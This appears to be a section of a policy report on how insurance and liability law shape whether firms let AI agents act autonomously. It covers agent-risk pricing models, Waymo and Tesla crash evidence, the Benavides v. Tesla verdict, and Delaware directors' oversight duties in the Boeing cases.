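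Trout and colleagues recommend a more detailed method, in which insurers base premiums on a system's specifications, safeguards and performance test scores. Human approval could lower the premium as one safeguard among many. An agent with tight spending limits and excellent scores could then cost less to insure than a mediocre system whose users approve every action.

Outsiders can rarely check which approach an insurer has taken. Insurers at Lloyd's sell much of their American business as "surplus lines", a category for unusual risks where insurers generally don't have to file their rates with state regulators. A firm may have to request two quotes, one with human approvers and one without, to learn how much they affect its premium.

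### Pricing each task by what the agent did

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, the computer scientists Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed public method for basing premiums on an agent's behaviour. They argue that an insurer cannot price cover for an agent from its model alone, because changing a record may do no harm in a test system and enormous harm at a bank. They therefore insure an "episode", which combines a customer, a task and a trace (the record of every action the agent took). Each episode also includes the value of the task, the assets at risk, the cost of human review and the expected claim.

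Their software reads the trace and scores each action. Irreversibility matters most because it multiplies the rest of the score. Reading a file has an irreversibility of zero, so it adds no risk however uncertain the agent was. Irreversibility is 0.8 for sending an email, 0.9 for a completed financial transaction and 1 for a permanent deletion. The rest of the score depends on how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it acted, and how easily the records could prove that it caused a loss.

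The software combines the scores into a risk for the whole episode, with extra weight on the most dangerous actions, and converts it into a probability of failure. It then estimates what the insurer would have to pay after the deductible and policy limit. The premium is

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR₉₅

CVaR₉₅ is the average claim in the worst 5 percent of cases. The θ term adds a percentage to the expected claim, and λ sets how much the customer pays towards the insurer's protection against very bad outcomes. Two tasks with the same average loss can therefore have different premiums if one occasionally causes a very large loss.

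In a worked example, a coding agent has to fix how a program reads dates and then update a live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. The ninth overwrites the live records without a trial run, which raises the estimated probability of failure from 5.9 to 22.6 percent. The final estimate is 22.1 percent, so with $29,200 at stake the expected loss is $6,453. The average loss in the worst cases is about $18,327. Xu and colleagues raise the expected loss by 5 percent (θ = 0.05), then add 30 percent of the worst-case average (λ = 0.3) and a $50 fee, which makes the premium $12,324.

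Few firms would pay that much to insure one database repair. But in the same model, a review costs a typical coding customer $80, so having someone check the ninth step would be worthwhile even if it prevented only 2 percent of the expected loss. The method would stop the agent at that step, because the action is hard to reverse and the probability of failure has passed a 15 percent threshold.

### When human review is worth its cost

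Under Xu and colleagues' general rule, a person should review an action when the expected reduction in claims at least equals the added cost of the review. The rule resembles the Learned Hand formula for negligence, except that the insurer applies it before anything has gone wrong and counts only losses it would have to pay.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to make payments for its clients. Each payment has a 1 percent chance of going to the wrong account, in which case the firm owes the client the full amount. A reviewer costs $10 per payment and catches four out of five errors. Review therefore prevents an expected loss of $1.60 on a $200 payment and $160 on a $20,000 payment. It is worth its cost only for payments above $1,250.

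If 950 of the payments are for $200 and 50 are for $20,000, the firm has three options. The table's charge for bad outcomes is an invented figure, about half the expected claims.

| Invented example, per 1,000 payments | No review | Review of the 50 large payments | Review of every payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $0 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Expected claims that remain | $11,900 | $3,900 | $2,380 |
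| Charge for bad outcomes | $6,000 | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Insurer's administration | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Total | $18,500 | $7,000 | $14,180 |

Xu and colleagues call a deployment viable when it is worth at least this total to the buyer. If the agent is worth $9,000 to the firm per 1,000 payments, it is viable only when people review the large payments and no others. Claims would push the total above $9,000 if people reviewed nothing, as would wages if they reviewed every payment.

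How well the rule works depends on how often clients recover their losses. Suppose they recover their money in only 40 percent of cases, because some never notice the error and others cannot prove carelessness. The insurer saves less by catching each error, so the payment above which review is worthwhile for it rises from $1,250 to $3,125. Payments between those amounts would go unchecked, although checking them would prevent more harm than it cost.

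### Results from simulated customers and coding records

Xu and colleagues first tested their pricing on a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes, with four types of customer whose average assets at risk ranged from $2,000 to $250,000. When everyone using the same product was charged the same premium, it differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode. Pricing by customer, task and trace reduced the average error to $569.

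Under the single premium, customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the safer customers then left, and the premium rose towards the cost of covering the financial firms. An insurer that cannot tell autonomous firms from human-directed ones could lose its human-directed customers in the same way.

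The improvement in pricing is impressive but partly built into the test. The simulator gave each task a probability of failure, which the pricing method had to estimate from agent actions generated from that same probability with some random noise. Real behaviour was less informative. On 5,000 records of coding agents at work, the risk score rated a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a more complex model that was harder to explain to customers, the figure was about 68 percent.

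The second main test used 1,000 real records from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' attempts to fix software. Better pricing did not reduce losses, since a premium only changes who pays for them. When the rule also sent risky episodes to a reviewer, 18.8 percent of episodes needed review, and the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases fell by 72 percent, to $3,069. A panel of AI models that recommended reviews achieved the same protection but flagged 51.3 percent of episodes. Stopping every deletion, database change and financial action meant reviewing 25.7 percent of episodes, and the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases was $5,018.

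The test used real agent actions but hypothetical losses. Xu and colleagues assigned each record a type of customer and a dollar value, and assumed how much of a loss a review would prevent. Nobody reviewed the actions while the agents were working, so the 72 percent figure depends heavily on that assumption. Reviewers as hurried as those Lockton worries about would prevent less of the loss.

Xu and colleagues had no insurer's history of paid claims from AI agents to check their dollar figures against, so they used public incidents to set the scale of losses and had experts examine 300 of the labels their software produced. The experts left 295 unchanged, but they fully accepted the software's reasons for the estimated loss in only 53.7 percent of cases and partly accepted them in the others. Xu and colleagues describe the results as evidence about which policies work better than others,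 not as final insurance rates.

The simulated insurer also struggled to stay solvent. With λ at 0.3, as in the $12,324 premium, premiums covered claims and administration only 23.8 percent of the time. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers found the cover worth buying. The simulation left out the capital and reinsurance a real insurer would have, but the result suggests that early premiums for agents could be high for reasons unrelated to any particular customer's behaviour.

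### Insurance as a replacement for routine review

Many firms have people approve an agent's work partly so that somebody is accountable when it makes an expensive mistake. Xu and colleagues think this is reasonable for high-risk actions but wasteful as a "default liability shield". They want human oversight where it reduces expected claims and worst-case losses. If an insurer has agreed to pay for the agent's mistakes, a firm no longer needs a person to approve every action just to have somebody to blame.

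The viability results support this. Even with λ at 1, 83.6 percent of the coding episodes were viable with no human review, and choosing the best control for each episode raised the share only to 83.9 percent. In the synthetic portfolio, which included more financial work, the same choice raised it from 51.5 to 67.5 percent. Review made more work insurable where a mistake could be very expensive, but for most of the coding tasks the firm could pay the premium and skip review.

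This gives firms a third option besides autonomous operation and human direction. In the earlier invented example, a fully liable firm paid $130 for an autonomous job and $115 for a human-directed one. Suppose an insurer's software picks out the riskiest quarter of jobs for human approval, which costs an average of $10 per job and reduces the expected harm from $70 to $30. Another $10 covers the insurer's expenses and profit, bringing the cost per job to $110. This is cheaper than full human direction even though the firm pays for all the harm, and three-quarters of the jobs need no human approval.

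Full liability and precise insurance could therefore produce mostly autonomous firms, with a small staff who check what the insurer considers dangerous. People would still make some large decisions, but the insurer's software would determine which ones. This differs greatly from the arrangement Drexler describes, in which people set the goals and choose among options.

The argument applies only to what Xu and colleagues call a defined role, which has a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of similar traces. They give a mathematical reason for this restriction. Before pricing by trace reliably beats pricing by product, the insurer needs a number of past episodes of roughly

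B⁴R⁴d / Δ²

Here B is the largest possible loss, R limits the size of the measurements taken from each trace, d is the number of those measurements, and Δ is how much information about losses the customer and trace add to the product's name. A defined role keeps d small by limiting what the agent can do and for how long. If B doubles and nothing else changes, the insurer needs 16 times as many episodes, so roles with the largest possible losses are the hardest to price.

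A general-purpose agent has no such boundary. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, a free agent that became popular with developers in early 2026 and could read its user's email, manage calendars, deploy code and run commands on the user's computer. Its trace from one day might have little in common with its trace from the next. Xu and colleagues also exclude open-ended exploration, agents that improve themselves and agents that create new goals while running. A company in which AI chose the strategy and ran everything, like those in Critch's production web, would fall well outside their method, although some of its individual tasks might qualify.

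Even in a narrow role, the history may go out of date before an insurer has collected enough of it. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, and argue that conventional actuarial models will always lag behind. They prefer test scores, which an insurer can collect again after each new release. But test scores don't measure how much a failure costs, which Xu and colleagues had to assume. Shared faults are another problem, because pricing each customer accurately doesn't help when one model update causes all of them to claim. Xu and colleagues conclude that this risk needs policy limits, reinsurance, exclusions or government support.

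### Moral hazard and insurers as regulators

Insurance also creates moral hazard. Before it buys insurance, the bookkeeping firm has a reason to review a $20,000 payment, because $10 of checking prevents $160 of expected loss. Once it has a policy that covers every error in full for a fixed premium, the firm would still pay the $10 for checking, but the insurer would save the $160, so a firm that only wants to reduce its costs will stop checking.

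An insurer can restore the incentive in several ways. With a $5,000 deductible, the firm bears the first $5,000 of each error, so the review saves it an expected $40 and again leaves it $10 better off. The insurer could also require a person to approve payments above $1,250 and refuse claims if nobody did. If it had access to the agent's records, it could raise the premium soon after the firm stopped checking. AI agents may be easier to monitor than employees, since software can record every tool an agent uses.

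These measures limit the damage from moral hazard, but Trout (2025) argues that insurance can also make firms more careful than they would be without it. Insurance could hardly improve the safety of a firm that already paid for all the harm it caused and judged its risks accurately, so Trout looks for situations in which uninsured firms take too little care. A firm may be unable to pay for a disaster, competition may push it to neglect safety, or its managers may underestimate rare events. An insurer that expects to pay the claims can then insist on precautions the firm would have skipped. How much insurance improves safety depends on the type of risk and customer, the insurer's expertise and the structure of the insurance market.

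Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents and thinks governments would probably have to require insurance against them. AIUC's five categories are mostly more ordinary losses, such as a false answer or a mistaken transaction. Firms already have a reason to prevent many of these, because customers notice them and go elsewhere. Trout's argument therefore supports insurance against disasters at the leading AI developers more than it supports the policies that AIUC, Trout's employer, currently sells.

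The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are doubtful because of what happened in cyber insurance. Supporters once expected cyber insurers to learn which security measures worked and to reward firms that used them. For years, insurers relied on short questionnaires, had little evidence about which measures prevented losses, and often competed on price. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers commonly put lawyers in charge of investigating a breach. The lawyers discouraged detailed written reports because the firm's opponents might obtain them in court, so insurers lost much of the information they needed to prevent later breaches.

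AI insurers could easily repeat this, because a firm whose agent has injured somebody will also want to avoid a written account of why. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers demand a structured forensic report before settling a major claim and pool their incident data. They admit that some parts of their plan are public goods, which benefit an insurer even if it contributes nothing. Each insurer therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, and a strict insurer could lose customers to a less demanding competitor.

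Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose around 2020, and many began to require multi-factor authentication. This suggests that insurers act on safety once claims threaten their profits, which may be late for a technology that changes within months. Trout and colleagues give more encouraging historical examples. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and the Closed Claims Project used pooled malpractice claims to develop better medical practice, which helped reduce deaths sharply. In both cases the hazards probably changed more slowly than AI agents do, so lessons from old claims stayed useful for longer.

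If AI insurers managed to do the same, they would make autonomous operation safer but would not necessarily keep people in charge. Suppose an insurer's tests and limits cost $5 per job in the earlier example and cut the expected harm of autonomous operation from $70 to $45. A firm that paid for all the harm it caused would then spend $110 on an autonomous job, $5 less than on a human-directed one.

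## Driverless cars, where insurance can favour autonomy

Driving offers the best evidence so far on whether autonomous operation does less harm than human operation. Robotaxis have carried passengers for years with nobody at the wheel, and researchers can compare their accidents per mile with those of human drivers in the same cities. If robotaxis have fewer accidents per mile, an insurer that sets premiums by expected claims will charge less to cover them than to cover human drivers.

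### Insurance claims against Waymo

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest public record. In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Other people bring these claims for injury or damaged property, so the claims approximate the harm that a firm might have to pay for. If another driver hits a Waymo car from behind, the crash would usually not lead to a claim against Waymo.

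Di Lillo and colleagues studied 25.3 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo faced nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). That was 88 and 92 percent fewer than human drivers in the same areas would have faced over the same distance, which implies about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims for human drivers. Compared with recent human-driven cars that have modern driver aids, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

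Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and two injury claims is a very small number. But even if Waymo was lucky and would average seven claims over that distance, that would still be about 70 percent below the human figure.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises an earlier study by the two companies because Swiss Re had to estimate how far its human drivers travelled. If they drove further than estimated, their real claim rate was lower. The objection is fair, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about eight to explain an 88 percent gap.

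These figures count claims rather than money, which is a more serious limitation for an insurer. If the average injury claim against a rich robotaxi company cost ten times as much as one against an ordinary driver, a 92 percent fall in the number of claims would reduce their total cost by only 20 percent.

### Independent crash studies

The newest independent follow-up is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US motor insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

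These reductions are smaller than those in the Swiss Re study, perhaps partly because IIHS counted every crash a Waymo car was in, even when someone else was at fault. Results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco and 4 percent above it in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

These numbers depend on some difficult judgements by IIHS. Companies must report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers never mention, so the researchers decided case by case which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22 percent of the 736 crashes they examined across all companies. A stricter or looser standard would change the result, though probably not enough to make Waymo look worse than human drivers overall.

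Waymo's own research covers more than 220 million miles and finds 94 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). No other US operator can offer a similar comparison, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. An insurer could reasonably charge Waymo less than a human taxi fleet, but would have no basis for giving Waymo's competitors a discount.

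Automated cars can also be safer on average but more dangerous in particular conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which they had fewer accidents than human drivers in most matched conditions, but about five times as many at dawn or dusk and twice as many while turning. That comparison grouped driverless cars with automated cars that had a person behind the wheel.

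### Lemonade's discount for Tesla drivers

Waymo's cars need no human supervision within their service areas. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) requires a driver who stays alert and ready to take over. Both fit the definition of autonomous operation, because the Tesla driver watches and can interrupt but doesn't approve each turn. Unlike Waymo's customers, however, Tesla's customers are legally responsible for stepping in.

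In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade began offering about 50 percent off its per-mile rate for miles driven by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software (Claims Journal, 2026). The car needs Hardware 4.0 or newer. Lemonade connects to the car with the owner's permission, counts the FSD miles automatically and charges the normal rate for the rest.

Customers save less than 50 percent on the whole bill, because Lemonade's pay-per-mile customers also pay a fixed base rate. Suppose the base is $40 a month and the normal rate is 6 cents a mile. A customer who drives 1,000 miles pays $100. If FSD drives 600 of those miles, the bill falls to $82.

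Lemonade launched the discount in Arizona, planned Oregon next, and expected to offer it later in the year in every state where it sells car insurance, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. It seems to have expanded more slowly than planned. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) lists only Arizona, Oregon and Washington as states where Lemonade charges by the mile, and says the FSD discount is available only in some states.

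Lemonade's chief business officer, Maya Prosor, said the data already show Tesla's system to be much safer than human driving. InsideEVs said it was unclear which data Lemonade was using. Tesla's own insurance business, which should know at least as much about the system, offers at most 10 percent off to drivers who use FSD more than half the time, according to Carscoops. Lemonade may have better pricing models, or it may be accepting a lower margin to attract Tesla owners.

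Even an accurate discount wouldn't prove that the software is safer than a human driver. People choose when to turn FSD on, and they may use it mostly on easy roads. Those miles would produce fewer claims whoever was driving, and an insurer could profitably charge less for them without knowing the reason.

Lemonade can see when the AI is in control and which software version is running, information that insurers of other businesses usually lack. If business insurers had similar access to their customers' AI agents, they could stop charging autonomous and human-directed firms the same premium. But Lemonade gets this information through Tesla, which profits when FSD looks safe.

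### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida shows what can happen when a car company relies on its customer to supervise. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

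McGee shared the blame. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system, on a road with a 45 mph speed limit. Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but it let him switch the system on elsewhere and keep using it after repeated warnings about inattention. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on that drive, and each time he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

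Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla for selling a defective product with inadequate warnings. They argued that the car should have had three further safeguards:

- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the victims' compensation totalled about $129 million, and Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

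In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations, one of which represents insurers, have asked the court to reverse the judgment. Their brief, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause new collisions. It also warns that manufacturers will abandon safety features if adding one obliges them to add several more.

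That argument is stronger for the braking system than for the other two safeguards. Tesla already knew which roads Autopilot was unsuitable for, and had told its customers. It had also built a lockout for inattentive drivers, and one of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

### What Tesla paid for

On the plaintiffs' main theories, the jury held Tesla liable for relying on a human supervisor without doing enough to make the supervision work, not for automating the car. A company could respond by supervising its drivers more closely, giving up automation, or improving the system until nobody has to watch it. Only the last option removes the person. It is the most difficult, but it also removes the defect that the jury punished.

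Human supervision still reduced what Tesla owed. Under Florida law each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share of the compensation, so Tesla did not owe McGee's 67 percent. His share was about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay, and he settled with the victims for an undisclosed amount. If a driverless taxi had caused the same crash, no driver would have taken two-thirds of the blame.

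The share of the harm that Tesla ends up paying for therefore depends heavily on the punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit those damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation.

| Possible result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Compared with the victims' total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The full award stands | $243 million | 188% |
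| The court caps punitive damages at three times | $170 million | 132% |
| The court removes punitive damages only | $43 million | 33% |
| The court enters judgment for Tesla | $0 | 0% |

Without punitive damages, having an inattentive driver would save Tesla two-thirds of the cost. That would be a poor incentive, because a company could keep a person in the seat mainly to take the blame.

The victims were also unusually well placed to sue because they were not driving. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would recover nothing, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The victims also needed evidence that Tesla held. Tesla denied having some of the crash data, but an outside researcher recovered it, and the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful"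 violations, according to Electrek.

A business that uses AI agents would not get the same protection from its own staff, because it is vicariously liable if an employee carelessly approves an agent's mistake. The developer is in Tesla's position. It sells an agent, tells customers to review the agent's work, and can later blame them for not doing so. *Benavides* suggests that this instruction may not be enough to protect a developer that can see customers ignoring it. However, the case is one jury's verdict under Florida product law. A state bill to limit the liability of companies that make these systems also died in committee in March 2026 but could return.

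### British and Californian rules

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a car's insurer to compensate the victim when the car causes an accident while driving itself, even if nobody was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else liable for the accident, such as the manufacturer of a defective system.

Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist, who loses £50,000.

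1. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer and only has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself.
2. The insurer pays the £50,000, less a deduction if the cyclist was partly to blame.
3. The insurer investigates, and claims the money back from the manufacturer if it can prove a defect.
4. If it can't, the £50,000 remains an insurance loss, and owners of self-driving cars pay for it through their premiums.

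The manufacturer can pass its share of the cost on through the price of the car, so owners may pay in either case. But the cyclist does not have to wait for the insurer and the manufacturer to settle a dispute over the software. If the owner had tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update, the insurer would still pay the cyclist and could then try to recover the money from the owner.

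The Act applies only to vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves safely. A car like McGee's would remain under the ordinary rules, where the victim has to prove that the driver was careless or the product defective.

Britain therefore treats autonomy more strictly than human driving, but this matters little if autonomy is much safer. Suppose a human-driven taxi causes 20 pence of harm per mile, and victims can prove carelessness for three-quarters of it. Its insurer pays 15 pence. If a driverless taxi causes 4 pence of harm per mile, its insurer pays all of it under the British rule, instead of the 3 pence it would pay under negligence. The stricter rule adds a penny per mile, but the driverless taxi is still 11 pence per mile cheaper to insure.

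California's Vehicle Code requires a manufacturer to show that it can cover $5 million of damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, before it tests automated cars on public roads or opens them to the public. The amount is the same whether or not a test car has a human safety driver, although a driverless permit has other conditions, such as a communication link to the car.

Five million dollars would have covered about 4 percent of the victims' loss in *Benavides*. The rule might keep a company with no money off the road, but it would hardly influence one the size of Waymo or Tesla. The amount they owe still depends on ordinary liability law.

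### Pricing software that keeps changing

Insurers can't assume Waymo's average crash record will hold in its next city or after its next software release. Jang examined 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million Waymo miles between June 2025 and April 2026. Crash rates differed widely between cities, with 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. The total includes minor crashes and crashes caused by other drivers, so it is of little use for comparing Waymo with human drivers.

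Actuaries deal with thin data by combining a city's own record with the overall average, in a method called credibility weighting:

estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Z runs from zero to one and rises as the city's own record becomes more informative. Austin had only 7 million miles, so Jang gives it a Z of 0.115. Its estimate is 11.5 percent of its own rate plus 88.5 percent of the average of 5.6, or about 6.1. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, has a Z of 0.455, so the average still gets more than half the weight in its estimate of 4.4.

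The uncertainty is much greater in a new city. For Miami, which Jang treats as having no record of its own, the model relies most on data from San Francisco because the two cities have similar streets. The 95 percent range for Miami runs from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a difference of about 250 times. The central estimate of 0.7 looks optimistic, since no city in the data had a rate below 2.9.

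Each software release can change the risk of a whole fleet overnight, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly. An autonomous fleet's past claims can therefore become a poor guide to its future risk, as they can for AI agents. If an insurer charges extra for this uncertainty, a safer autonomous fleet could pay more than its expected claims justify, at least for a while.

### How far this carries over to running a firm

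When premiums are based on expected loss, the option that does less harm costs less to insure. Where autonomy is safer, the break-even condition implies that stricter liability would speed up the replacement of people. Robotaxis seem to roughly fit this case, although neither the claims study nor the crash studies show what Waymo pays for insurance.

Firms in other industries are harder to judge, partly because the Waymo studies compare AI acting alone with people driving unaided, while a company that uses AI agents must choose between AI acting alone and AI with a person approving its work. The closest equivalent on the road would compare driverless with supervised automation. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable crashes in which a person was supervising a Waymo car, but its published results include no crash rate for those miles. It warns that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers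 trust the technology too much, so a supervised system may be less safe than it sounds. Human direction is more promising in an office than in a car, because approving a payment before it goes out is easier than taking the wheel in time.

Motor insurance is also compulsory in Britain and nearly all US states, so a reckless operator can't legally save money by going without it. But a firm can usually choose whether to buy general liability insurance, and its policy may exclude AI.

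Crashes are also frequent, fairly similar and difficult to hide. IIHS could compare Waymo's driving with 222 billion miles of human driving. Nobody has a comparable record of how often human managers choose a bad supplier or wrongly refuse a refund. Without one, an insurer cannot tell whether an AI that makes such a mistake once in 500 decisions deserves a discount. Even on the roads, about half of all crashes go unreported. Office mistakes probably go unreported more often, since many victims never learn of them.

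Exposure is also easier to measure for driving than for business decisions. Insurers can count miles and adjust for differences between Phoenix and San Francisco, but a business decision might concern a $20 refund or a $20 million contract. The agent policies that price each task separately try to solve this, though they work only for narrow roles with a long record of similar tasks.

The lesson from driving therefore applies best to routine work that firms do in large volumes and can check afterwards, such as paying invoices, processing insurance claims or answering account questions. A bank that already records its clerks' error rates could show an insurer that its AI makes fewer costly mistakes and ask for a lower premium, which could make it cheaper to remove people from that work. Insurers may never see enough similar cases of hiring executives, entering a new market or setting a company's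 strategy to learn whether AI or people do less harm.

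## The Boeing lawsuits and directors' duty to oversee autonomous AI

A company's senior managers and board of directors decide which executives to hire, which markets to enter and what strategy to follow. If directors hand these decisions to AI and it goes badly, shareholders may sue the directors. Fear of personal liability might lead directors to keep people in charge even where insurance premiums and claims from outsiders give the company no reason to.

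Most large US companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts largely determine how serious that threat is. One Delaware judge reached opposite results in two suits against Boeing's directors. The first suit arose from software that could push an aircraft's nose down without a pilot's approval, though neither suit concerned AI.

### How directors become liable for poor oversight

Delaware judges rarely second-guess business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted loyally, in good faith and on an informed basis, and do not assess whether the decision was good. Shareholders have to rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally.

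Directors also owe a duty of care, but they breach it only through gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Even then they seldom pay damages, because most large companies have a clause in their charter, the document that establishes the company, that protects directors from damages for carelessness, as Delaware allows. The clause cannot protect directors who act disloyally or in bad faith, so shareholders who sue over poor oversight have to allege bad faith.

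The duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 case about a health-services company. According to Caddell, prosecutors were investigating whether the company had illegally paid doctors to refer patients to it. The judge wrote that directors must try to ensure that they hear about such problems. He also called a claim that directors failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

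In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed how difficult it is to hold directors liable for failed oversight. The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because staff failed to report suspicious transactions, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. The bank already had reporting policies, which an employee had not followed, and the shareholders' suit failed. The court held that directors are liable if they set up no reporting system or consciously fail to monitor the one they have. In either case, they must have known "that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations", as Compliance Week quotes the ruling.

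*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can get past this test. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. In the year before the outbreak, managers had received ten reports of listeria that allegedly never reached the board (VanHofwegen, *Marchand v. Barnhill*). The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for the company. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses that the facts were unusual.

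Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so shareholders must first show that the board cannot judge the matter fairly, usually by alleging specific facts under which most of the directors would likely be liable. Most oversight suits fail at this stage. According to a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, an oversight claim involving a public company's director may have reached trial for the first time in July 2025, when Meta's shareholders sought $8 billion.

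### The 737 MAX ruling of 2021

Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in 2011 as an updated version of an older jet. The MAX's larger engines tended to tilt the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a single external sensor that was prone to false readings. Boeing found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would respond within four. The manuals for US airlines did not explain the software. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS forced two of the jets into crashes that killed 346 people.

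Public pension funds that owned Boeing shares sued the directors. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed both kinds of oversight claim to proceed, accepting the shareholders' detailed allegations as true, as a judge must at this stage.

The first claim was that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety. No committee was responsible for safety, and directors did not regularly discuss it. The internal body that handled safety complaints had no way to report to them. In 2018 an engineer who managed production at the MAX factory warned that "all my internal warning bells are going off", but the board never heard about it. The regulator had approved the jet, but Zurn held that meeting regulatory requirements did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring safety. By the same reasoning, a certificate for an AI agent would not be enough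 to show that a board was overseeing it.

The second claim was that the directors ignored the first crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to email them about it and told them that the fleet was safe. They accepted this, held an optional call, and in February 2019, a month before the second crash, formally decided to delay any investigation.

Shareholders usually have to ask a judge to infer bad faith from what a board failed to do, but Boeing's shareholders could also cite the directors' own words. After the second crash, one director proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and recalled that another company's board had begun every meeting with safety. Another director, David Calhoun, told newspapers that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet. On the facts alleged, the board had done neither. Zurn concluded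 that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million. According to the Associated Press' *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021), the directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, less fees and expenses. No director paid anything or admitted wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to reforms, including a board committee on aerospace safety that would receive regular reports.

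### The door-plug ruling of 2026

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back, recorded their removal or inspected the work. Regulators later alleged 97 violations by Boeing and its supplier, and shareholders sued again. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026), the shareholders argued that companies that promise reforms and then fail again should face stiffer liability.

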